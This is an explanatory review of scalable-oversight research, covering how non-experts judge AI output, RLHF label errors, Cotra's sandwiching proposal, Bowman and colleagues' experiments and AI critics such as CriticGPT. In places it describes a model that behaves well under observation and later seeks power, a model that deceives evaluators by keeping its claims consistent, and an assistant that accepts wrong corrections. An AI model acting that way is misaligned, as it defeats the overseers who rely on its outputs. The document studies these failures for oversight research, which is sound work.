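# Helping non-experts match expert judgements of AI output, and training strong models on weak supervision

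## The problem of judging work you could not do yourself

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from people's judgements of their output. A person reads two answers and picks the better one, and the developer uses that choice to adjust the model. This works as long as the person can tell which answer is better. When the output is a computer program, a diagnosis or a piece of research, the person may lack the knowledge or time to judge it correctly, and the model is then trained on wrong judgements as well as right ones.

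*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A database lists students and their pets, and someone wants the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A language model proposes two programs. One collects the first names of dog owners and the first names of cat owners, and returns the names on both lists. The other looks for individual students who own both animals. On most databases the two return the same answer. They differ when one Alice owns a dog and a different Alice owns a cat, because the program that compares names then wrongly returns "Alice". Someone has to choose between the programs if the choice is to serve as training data, but a person who cannot read code has no way of spotting this error, and even experts find it hard to pick the right program by eye.

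Zhong and colleagues got round the difficulty by changing the question. Their software builds a tiny database in which Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, runs the candidate programs on it, and asks the person which output is right. That takes no programming. After each answer the software revises its estimate of which program is correct, using Bayes' rule:

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) · p(r | s(i))

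Here s is a candidate program, p(s) its probability before the question, i the small database, s(i) the program's output on it, and r the person's answer. The last factor allows for people choosing the wrong output, so one mistake lowers a program's probability without ruling it out. The software looks for the database whose answer should be most informative, limited to 30 records so that a person can understand it. Eleven non-programmers used this method on 240 requests. The resulting programs were correct 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first choice of Codex, the OpenAI model that wrote the candidates. The database experts who originally labelled the same requests also scored 75%.

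Two of the researchers used the same software to make the answer key, so the key may favour it somewhat, though the original dataset's corresponding author endorsed their corrections. The larger limit is that the method only works for output that can be run on a small input, which excludes medical advice and literature reviews.

Without such a device, people do badly. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals, none with professional experience of programming or data science, plain-language accounts of eight analyses of sales data by a language model. A note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best at finding flaws earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. No flaw was noticed by all ten participants, and some serious ones were noticed by none of them. In one task the model had to find the best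 price between $800 and $1,200 and tried only $1,000, which five people noticed. Most missed that an analysis of sales peaks had left out holidays, although noticing this takes knowledge of marketing rather than statistics. Ten people are too few for exact rates, but the warnings and the bonus should have made detection easier than it is in an ordinary office. Technical training does not solve the problem either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that programmers judged model-written claims about code poorly and with too much confidence.

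### How a verdict becomes a training target

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. A label is a person's verdict on an example, while the ground truth is the correct answer, whatever the label. Even experts' labels can differ from the ground truth. When Zhong and colleagues rechecked the experts' 240 database programs, they corrected 61 of them.

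The best-known way of training on verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict them. Third, they have the first model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

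Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the recipe at OpenAI by turning the text-predictor GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). For each pair, with y_w the answer the contractor preferred and y_l the one rejected, training reduces the quantity

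−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one. In the last step the model answered 31,000 prompts for which no person had supplied a label, and the reward model alone did the scoring.

That formula does not include ground truth. As Ouyang and colleagues explain, the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that eight evaluators in ten prefer the correct pet program and two carelessly choose the faulty one. A reward model that fits these choices scores the correct program higher by ln(8/2), about 1.4. The careless choices narrow the gap, but the order is right. Now suppose that the faulty program looks tidier and seven in ten prefer it for that reason.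 The faulty program leads by ln(7/3), about 0.85, and hiring more evaluators of the same kind only reinforces the wrong order. This is a systematic error, a mistake with a pattern that a model can learn. The reward model may well go on to score tidy-looking programs highly on prompts nobody has checked, and the reinforcement learning step favours whatever scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, but the penalty does not steer it towards correct answers.

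The usual figures for the quality of such data do not expose the problem. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and their reward models predicted the contractors' choices about 72% of the time. Both are measures of agreement. The headline result, that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, is a preference too, so an error that labellers shared would count there as a success. (The team also ran separate tests of truthfulness, on which its models did better than GPT-3.)

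Careful evaluators do not fully remove the difficulty. Lambert points out that the answer chosen in a comparison is often incorrect, since it was only preferred to the other answers shown, and all of them may be wrong. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses mathematics from voting theory to argue that training on even unlimited, error-free rankings can fail to produce a nearly optimal model, because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much.

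For some tasks, developers can avoid human verdicts because a program can check a sum or run code against tests. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a larger process in which these automatic rewards have a growing share. For tasks without such a check, RLHF relies on the assumption, which he calls a core intuition of the method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Virk and Liu's marketing staff show how that assumption can fail.

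### What a model can do and what it does

A model's response to a request may not reflect its ability. Lambert gives the example of asking two models who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models correctly named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model trained only to predict text, then ran on through the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, gave Bush's dates in office and stopped. Lambert thinks much of this later training draws out ability already present in the base model, although he thinks this account fits light training better than the very heavy reinforcement learning now applied to the leading models.

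If the model already has the ability, flawed labels might do less damage than feared, since they would only have to indicate the task, not teach it. A developer can therefore try to improve either the verdict or what the model learns from a flawed one. To improve the verdict, the developer gives a non-expert evaluator, someone who cannot judge the output reliably unaided, enough help to reach the judgement an expert would have reached. Such methods are called scalable oversight when their designers intend them to stay reliable as models overtake the people supervising them. To improve what the model learns, the developer accepts that some labels are wrong and tries to train a model that does better than its labels. Researchers test whether this is possible by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

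### Cotra's proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a plan for studying how people can judge work they could not do themselves. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and writing in a personal capacity, started with health advice. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. She asked how people who know less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had it.

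She wanted researchers to practise on tasks of this kind, which she called fuzzy because no simple automatic signal measures how well the model is doing. Go is not fuzzy in this sense, because AlphaGo Zero can be trained on wins and losses even though top players might not recognise some of its moves as good. She also thought it was not enough for a model to write better than people if evaluators could still judge its output. She cited work from 2020 in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than those the posters had written, but the evaluators could still broadly tell good summaries from bad.

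Cotra proposed an approach she called sandwiching, in which researchers take a model that is more capable at a task than one group of people and less capable than another, then find a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In each of her three examples, researchers first fine-tune a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts. They then try to match that model using a process that non-experts can carry out.

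- For coding, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. People who cannot code, or could not solve the puzzles, must match the result.
- For long answers to questions in a field such as economics or physics, specialists set the standard, and people who know very little about the field must match it.
- For translation between English and French, the standard comes from people fluent in both. Those who must match it are fluent in one and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary.

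Cotra deliberately ruled out simply hiring the engineers, as a company that only wanted a good coding model would do, because she cared about the case where no engineer is good enough. The experts' knowledge must also stay out of the tools that assist the less capable group. Otherwise, a success would be weak evidence that the method works on tasks that have no experts. She also asked for methods that carry over from one field to another, and for an argument or a demonstration that a model ten or a hundred times bigger would not need much more human effort.

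She guessed that a solution would combine four approaches. Models could help people judge, for instance by explaining technical terms or finding and summarising the relevant papers. Researchers could split a problem into pieces and share them among many people. Models could explain their own output in simpler terms, tied to things the evaluator already understands. Finally, researchers would have to learn how to train the raters and separate their good judgements from noise and mistakes.

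The pet-database experiment uses something close to two of these. The two Alices turn a question about code into one about pets, and the software weighs each answer by how far it trusts the person giving it. The evidence for simpler explanation is more mixed. In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu rewrote the model's account of its analysis as separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed that it had tried only one price. When the researchers added two alternative methods at each step to prompt comparison, only four of nine noticed. On half of the eight tasks, though, the people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. Groups of nine are too small to show why, but some participants found the alternatives too technical, which suggests that extra information can hinder a non-expert as easily as help.

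Sandwiching also requires human experts, and Cotra knew that some tasks would eventually have none. She argued that if the same tools work in several fields and for people at several skill levels, with no expert knowledge built in, there is no particular reason for them to stop working when a model becomes slightly better than the best human. That argument is reasonable for a small step, but it is much weaker for a model far better than any human. For that case she offered only tentative ideas, such as giving experts and non-experts the same assistance and checking whether the models they train turn out similar.

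### The objection from hidden disloyalty

The first objection in Cotra's own list concerns models far more capable than GPT-3. Such a model might understand that it is in training, behave helpfully to get through it, and seek power afterwards. People who work on AI risk call this a treacherous turn. Practice with a model that beats crowd workers at health advice might not teach anyone how to deal with it before it is too late. Sandwiching seems especially vulnerable because evaluators judge what the model produces under observation. Such a model would produce good work for as long as it was observed, so even evaluators who judged that work perfectly would not discover that the model would later seek power.

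Cotra conceded much of this. She was very uncertain how relevant the work would be, and she called it a weakness that her projects did not specifically target treachery. She argued in part that only some conceptual research aimed directly at a long-term solution, with unclear prospects, and that nothing as practical and easy to expand addressed the problem directly. This comparison helps in deciding where to put researchers but does not reduce the danger, and she acknowledged in a footnote that one could think every approach that fails to confront treachery directly is doomed.

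Her other replies are more substantive. She thought it fairly likely that small instances of treachery would come before full-blown treachery, and that researchers with experience of large models could look for them while the models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm. This prediction fails if the early instances are well hidden. She also thought a significant fraction of the risk comes from more mundane failures, where people train a capable model towards the wrong target and the model deceives no one. Better verdicts would help with those failures even if her prediction about small treacheries is wrong.

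## Experiments that place a model between non-experts and experts

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, turned Cotra's untested sandwiching proposal into a protocol and tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The protocol has three parties. The expert evaluators know everything they need to judge the work, and they judge it in good faith. The non-expert participants understand the goal of the task and want it done well, but they lack the skill or knowledge to do it themselves or to check the model reliably. The model has most or all of the skills the task needs, but answers unreliably when simply asked.

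The condition on the model matters, because no supervision can draw out an ability that is not there. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention makes it perform well, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data or adding a few solved examples to the request. If a capable model still does badly when asked directly, they call it misaligned on that task. The experiment then tests whether non-experts can get the better performance out of it, in four steps:

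1. The researchers choose a task and a method of supervision, for instance questioning the model in a chat.
2. In the inner loop, the non-experts use the method to make the model perform the task. They try, inspect the results and try again until they are convinced that the model does it well. They get no help from the experts, and may not consult anything experts have already written on the subject.
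3. The experts examine the model's work and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision.
4. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method in the light of the experts' findings and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of this kind is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

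For health advice, people with no medical training might ask the model the same question in many different ways and accept only advice that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. Clinicians would see the accepted advice only at the end. The ban on expert material prevents a developer from just fine-tuning the model on a collection of expert medical advice, which a commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* worried would make the problem too easy.

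The aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, before any expert has seen the result. The outer loop exists only because the researchers chose a task that some people can judge. Once a model is better than every expert, nobody can tell its supervisors that they were fooled. If a method for health advice worked only after clinicians had corrected it, its success would be the kind of weak evidence Cotra wanted to avoid. The non-experts must also recognise for themselves when the model is good enough, because reaching the right result does not solve the problem if they cannot tell it from a wrong one.

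### How researchers make someone a non-expert

The most direct way to set up such an experiment is to recruit people who have never studied the subject. This imitates a future in which models use knowledge and concepts that no person has. GPQA, a set of science questions by David Rein and colleagues that the paper's title calls "Google-proof", shows how large the gap between experts and non-experts can be. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that compares models on the hardest 198 questions, specialists with PhDs answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with access to the web got 34%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so searching the web did little to replace training in the field. Specialists who get about a third of the answers wrong are also imperfect judges of anyone else's answers, which is a concern for sandwiching.

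Researchers can also hide part of the material from the evaluator. For example, the model reads a whole scientific paper while the evaluator sees only the abstract. This imitates a future supervisor whose model might have read more documents or code than any person could read. A third method is to limit the evaluator's time, which imitates a supervisor who could check any single output but has far too many to check them all.

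Hiding text or limiting time is convenient because it can make almost anyone a non-expert, and the same person without the restriction can serve as the expert. But these restrictions do not reduce the evaluator's ability to understand the material. Someone who has not had time to read a story can still recognise a decisive sentence once the model points to it, whereas someone who has never studied law may read the decisive sentence of a contract and not see why it matters. Success under a time limit is therefore weaker evidence about models whose reasoning no one can follow.

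A weaker language model can also take the non-expert's place, which shortens an experiment from weeks to hours. But if the stronger model has no tendency to mislead, the weaker one does best by handing it the whole task, and the experiment then involves no supervision.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned with RLHF to be helpful.

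The team used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, so most people don't know enough to answer many of its questions. QuALITY asks about texts of about 5,000 words, mostly stories, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, while the assistant had the full text.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten participants, five for each set. They first answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without any help. For each answer, they chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% to certain. Their pay was at least $20 an hour and did not depend on accuracy.

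The team then left out one participant from each group. The one on MMLU had scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%, and the one on QuALITY had scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both had beaten the model's best result, and sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the unaided participants. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. The team acknowledged that leaving them out makes it harder to see cases in which the assistant does not help at all.

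The results cover the remaining eight people:

| Condition | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy (%) | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model given five solved examples | 61.9 | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
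| Person with model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

The weighted votes give more weight to confident participants. For the best-of-20 result, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a reward model chose one version, and the model based its answer on that version. For MMLU, the prompt also included five solved examples, but QuALITY's texts were too long for this. Calibration error measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. If people are right 39% of the time when they say they are 42% sure, the error at that confidence level is 3 points. The table gives the average over the five levels.

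On both sets, a person with the assistant beat the model's best result by about ten points. The share of the expert gap closed shows how far that person had come towards expert accuracy:

(assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 0.55

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 0.63

A value of 0 means that the assistant did not help, and 1 means that non-experts using it matched the experts. The two figures are approximate because no expert took part. The 90% for MMLU is what the benchmark's creators assumed a committee of specialists would score. If the true figure were 85%, the share would rise to 0.65. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from ordinary readers who had no time limit.

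The measure also counts the model's work as the participants' own. Someone who simply copied the model's best-of-20 answers would have closed 0.26 of the gap on MMLU and 0.41 on QuALITY. Relative to that baseline, the participants themselves contributed 0.29 on MMLU and 0.22 on QuALITY. This is still a real gain, and it is the part that matters for oversight, because someone who copies the model's answers isn't checking them.

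The share of the gap closed changes again when votes are compared with votes, to 0.50 on MMLU and 0.83 on QuALITY. Once people had the assistant, voting added nine points on QuALITY but less than three on MMLU. One possible reason is that the MMLU participants all accepted the same false claims from the same model and so shared a systematic error.

### What the participants did

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it best to gather definitions before asking for an overall answer, and one said this avoided being primed by a false answer. In one question, a landowner sells fields on condition that any later plots have at least two acres and contain only single-family houses, and the participant must name the type of condition. The participant asked what a negative covenant was (a promise not to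 do something), then about the other options, and then which option a limit on plot size would be. After clearing the conversation, the participant asked the assistant the whole question. Both times, the assistant correctly chose "negative covenant".

Participants cleared the conversation because the assistant tended not to contradict its earlier statements. For the same reason, some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, started a new conversation for each one, and watched for inconsistencies. The assistant also accepted corrections too readily, even when the correction was wrong. An MMLU question took 10.9 turns of conversation on average and two resets.

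QuALITY conversations were shorter, averaging 6.3 turns, with hardly any resets. Participants asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. Even a paraphrase often included a distinctive word, such as the name of a planet, that led them to the right passage. They could therefore check the assistant's claims against the story, while MMLU participants had only their own knowledge to check against.

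A question about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment shows how the MMLU strategies could fail. In separate conversations, the participant asked whether it was the laissez-faire style and whether it was the authoritarian style. The assistant rejected both and praised leaders who involve their followers. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". Resetting the conversation exposes inconsistent answers, but it did not help here because the model made the same mistake each time.

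The assistant made people more confident as well as more accurate. On QuALITY, their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%, so calibration improved. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, five points above their accuracy.

More seriously, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions but was right on only 81% of those. They accounted for about 16 of the vote's 22 errors. Keeping only the most confident labels would thus have raised label accuracy from 78% to just 81%. On QuALITY, where 89 questions reached the maximum, it would have raised accuracy from 86% to 88%.

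This overconfidence comes partly from the formula used to combine the votes, which multiplies the participants' probabilities as though each person had separate evidence. If three people are each 80% sure of the same option, the combined probability is above 99%. But these participants had all questioned the same assistant, so three people repeating its claim provide little more evidence than one person would.

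### What the design could not show

After each question, the software told participants the correct answer, because Bowman and colleagues wanted them to try a wide range of strategies and see which worked. There is little sign that this feedback raised scores, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second half of the assisted questions. But it spared participants one of the hardest parts of the protocol, deciding without help whether their method was reliable enough to use. The experiment therefore did not test whether they could succeed on the first attempt.

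Using answer keys instead of experts made the test cheap but limited what it could measure. An answer key can mark an option as wrong, but it can't distinguish a harmless slip in health advice from a dangerous one or show how well the model would have performed under an expert's supervision. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had probably been trained on some similar tasks, whereas oversight matters most when a model does something unlike its training.

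The assistant also was not trying to mislead anyone. It invented facts and reasoned badly, but participants could often catch these errors because they were inconsistent with each other. A model trying to get a wrong answer accepted would benefit from keeping its claims consistent. Experiments can create this incentive by assigning a model the wrong answer to defend, as debate does.

The MMLU participants may not have been supervising the model at all. They scored 57.2% alone, the same as the model when asked directly, and their unaided vote slightly beat the model's best result. People who know different things from the model can gain a great deal by answering when they know and accepting the model's answer when they do not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined the conversation records and found that correct MMLU answers followed shorter conversations,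 which fits this strategy. Conversations averaged 4.5 human turns for correct answers and 5.6 for wrong ones. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8.

The pattern is inconclusive, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference in either dataset. The doubt therefore applies mainly to MMLU, and the participants who could search a text for the assistant's quotations may well have been checking its work.

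Recchia and colleagues then tested people who had little knowledge of their own to add. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They then questioned the model, with written advice describing the strategies from the earlier experiment, and were right 71% of the time. Copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%.

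Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but their overall score of 71% implies that they also went wrong in roughly 100 cases where the model was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, participants got the right answer because the model happened to favour it when they asked. In another 40, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies, which are skills that oversight needs. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived competently or was consistently mistaken.

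The two experiments are not directly comparable. Bowman and colleagues had a few committed participants who each worked through 100 questions and learned the answer to every one, whereas the later participants spent a median of seven minutes on each of four questions. Still, the ten-point gain over the model in 2022 seems to have depended on what the participants already knew or could look up, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

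### When the model overtakes the experts

Sandwiching needs a task on which experts are still better than the model, and better models have made such tasks scarcer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the 198 hardest GPQA questions, according to Artificial Analysis. The specialists' 65% seems to refer to the full GPQA set, so the comparison is rough, but using the same questions seems very unlikely to reverse the order. With these numbers, a non-expert who copied every answer from the model would close about 2.0 times the expert gap, so a measure that was meant to stop at 1 would reward them for doing no checking.

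Researchers can still score such an experiment with a correct answer key, but they would learn little from it. A supervisor could improve on Astra's answers to only about seven of the 198 questions, and the key may be wrong on some of those. Researchers could use an older model that still falls between non-experts and experts, but they would then be studying how people supervise a model whose mistakes may be much easier to spot than those of current models.

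The same change has occurred in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices assisted by language models, experts, and models working alone. On the MBCT benchmark, the assisted novices scored 0.253, the experts 0.325 and the models alone 0.492, so the experts could still have corrected the novices but not the models. On HPCT, the assisted novices scored 0.413 and the average model 0.411, both well above the experts' 0.310. Assisted novices also beat experts on VCT, by 0.277 to 0.222.

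Assisted novices did score higher than the best model alone (0.278 against 0.211) on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by specialists in many subjects. Such questions may still be useful for testing what a person contributes, at least until models improve on them.

Tasks without a short, checkable answer have remained better suited to these experiments. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a leading model agreed with the experts' consensus far less than a system calibrated to the experts did, on every measure used, and that repeatedly rewriting the model's instructions did not close the gap. The system's intended uses include judging whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or whether health advice is clinically appropriate, which are close to the fuzzy tasks Cotra wanted people to practise on. However, the result depends on treating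 the consensus as correct. If a model identified something the experts had missed, the score would count that as an error, so agreement with experts cannot show whether a model has overtaken them.

Some problems are too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is based on the observation that a specialist who cannot solve such a problem can often still rule out a particular answer. These judgements can partly substitute for the missing expert, though ruling out one answer gives little information about which of the others is right.

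Other tasks still qualify because the model lacks information that only the user has. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a person who knows little about software development wants a program built, and the model writes the requirements document, which sets out what the program should do. The user cannot fully specify the program or reliably check the result. Under the protocol, an expert evaluator takes no part in the writing, and the document's score depends on how well it reflects what the user wanted.

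A commenter on Cotra's proposal had described the same difficulty using the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants, and the owner cannot tell whether the contract provides it. The expert here would be an owner who also knew contract law. A model can outscore every lawyer on an exam and still write a worse contract than that person would, so the task has an expert who outperforms the model. Grading the contract takes more work than checking an answer key, because someone has to compare the whole document with what the owner wanted.

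## Giving the evaluator an AI assistant or critic

The non-experts who questioned a chat assistant had to work out for themselves which of its claims to doubt. A critic is a language model that does this for the evaluator. It receives a question and another model's answer and writes a critique of the answer's flaws. The evaluator checks whether the alleged flaws are real and then gives a verdict.

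*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from work at OpenAI. A user wants a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with the characters "/safedir". The critic quotes this check and objects that someone could get round it by giving another folder a similar name. An evaluator who never suspected that line can now test the objection with a single made-up path, such as "/safedir-private/passwords". This path starts with "/safedir" but lies outside the folder, so the objection is correct.

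The critique gives the evaluator one claim about one line to check. Without it, the evaluator would have to think of every way each line might fail, and would never know whether they had missed one. The evaluator still has to understand the claim, and McAleese and colleagues worried that even experienced programmers might struggle to confirm an obscure one. A critique also doesn't help the evaluator find flaws it leaves out.

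Skill at solving problems also doesn't guarantee that a model will be a good critic. Recchia and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could solve the same problems from scratch.

### Training a critic

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to point out flaws in summaries and showed its critiques to the people evaluating them. The evaluators found more flaws than they did without help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, put the increase at about 50%. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. The evaluators took only a little longer, mainly because they had more flaws to write down, and they gave the summaries lower ratings.

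The evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that people copied them without much thought. The model had also learned from data produced by the same pool of evaluators. Saunders and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to make these people more careful at a task they could already do. The method is useful for tired or hurried evaluators, but the result does not show that a critic can make up for knowledge they lack.

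McAleese and colleagues wanted a critic for harder material, and trained one called CriticGPT with RLHF. To rank its critiques, people had to know what was really wrong with the program. The team solved this by having contractors put the bugs in themselves:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, then explains the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. (The team did not enforce this strictly.)
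3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques alongside the explanation from step 1. The ratings cover whether a critique names the inserted bug, whether it leaves out anything serious, whether it contains invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it is overall.
4. The overall rankings train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained on unaltered programs performed worse than those trained on programs with inserted bugs. The team roughly estimates that a developer using a bigger model instead of this training would need about 30 times as much computing power in the first stage of training to miss as few of the inserted bugs.

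### Real bugs and invented ones

The contractors who competed with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Other contractors, who did not know who or what had written each critique, preferred the model's critiques of these programs to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On programs with bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, they preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time.

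The inserted bugs were harder to spot and usually more serious, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models make. The natural bugs were real ChatGPT mistakes, but a contractor had already noticed each one, so the set favours bugs that people find easily. Evaluators most need help with the natural mistakes they miss, and neither set contains these. The nearest evidence comes from ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, where the critics found hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks unrelated to code. These errors show that evaluators do miss natural mistakes, but not what share of them a critic finds.

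A critic can also report bugs that do not exist, and longer critiques contain more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues control the balance with a search. The critic produces 28 samples for each program, and the software chooses the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages the critique quotes

A larger k favours critiques with more complaints. At the usual setting, CriticGPT quoted about four passages per program.

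The best setting depends on who reads the critique. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A cautious critic finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 8 sound programs. A more talkative one finds 16 and wrongly flags 24. An expert who can dismiss the false complaints is better off with the talkative critic. A non-expert who believes every complaint and approves every other program would make 16 mistakes with the cautious critic and 28 with the talkative one. The talkative critic would still halve that person's false approval rate (the share of wrong outputs accepted as right) from 40% to 20%, but the person would reject 24 good programs instead of 8.

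McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their own review. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they caught about as many real bugs and contained fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mostly by removing false complaints. They were experienced programmers, and someone who cannot read code would find this much harder.

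### Naming the actual error

An evaluator can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. The correct verdict may then come from luck or from a habit that fails on harder problems. To measure this, Recchia and colleagues built the five *FindTheFlaws* datasets, which cover medicine, law, science and mathematics, programming and Lojban. Each contains long solutions with experts' notes on their flaws. An evaluator gets one score for saying whether a solution is flawed and another for naming the flaw the experts identified.

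Judging answers to the medical questions was hard even for specialists. A version of GPT-4 had answered most of these questions wrongly. Clinicians judged 57.7% of the model's answers correctly and named the actual error in 34.4% of the flawed ones. Almost all the language models tested did better on both measures. The clinicians' false approval rate was about 56%, although they could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Most of them had trained in Britain, while the questions came from American exams, and the researchers think a panel of clinicians might have done better than one.

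In another test, programmers read an argument about whether a piece of code was correct, a task similar to reading a critique. In 92.2% of cases, they could tell whether the argument had reached the right verdict. When the argument was wrong, their account of the problem matched the reference account only 59.6% of the time. This fell to 26.4% for arguments that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Such an argument might correctly say that a program has a bug but blame the wrong line. If a developer rewarded a critic whenever the evaluator's verdict was correct, the critic would be rewarded for that false explanation too.

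The 26.4% probably exaggerates the problem, because a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and experts can describe the same error differently. But language models showed a similar gap. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at identifying whether a solution was flawed, but clearly worse at locating the flaw. A test that scores only verdicts would therefore make GPT-4o look like a better critic than it is.

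### When help lowers accuracy

Even a critic that is usually right can leave the evaluator with worse verdicts than the critic would have given alone. Consider a verdict with two options, right or wrong, and an assistant whose verdict is correct 80% of the time. The evaluator accepts correct advice at rate a and rejects incorrect advice at rate r. Since there are only two options, rejecting incorrect advice always gives the correct verdict. The team's accuracy is

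0.8a + 0.2r

The team beats the assistant when this exceeds 0.8, which means that

0.2r > 0.8(1 − a), or r > 4(1 − a)

Correct advice is four times as common as incorrect advice, so every 1% of the correct advice that the evaluator rejects cancels the benefit of catching 4% of the incorrect advice. For an assistant that is right with probability p, this ratio is p/(1 − p), which is 19 when p is 95%.

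| Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice the evaluator must reject, assistant 80% right | Same, assistant 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | more than 4% | more than 19% |
| 95% | more than 20% | more than 95% |
| 90% | more than 40% | impossible |
| 80% | more than 80% | impossible |

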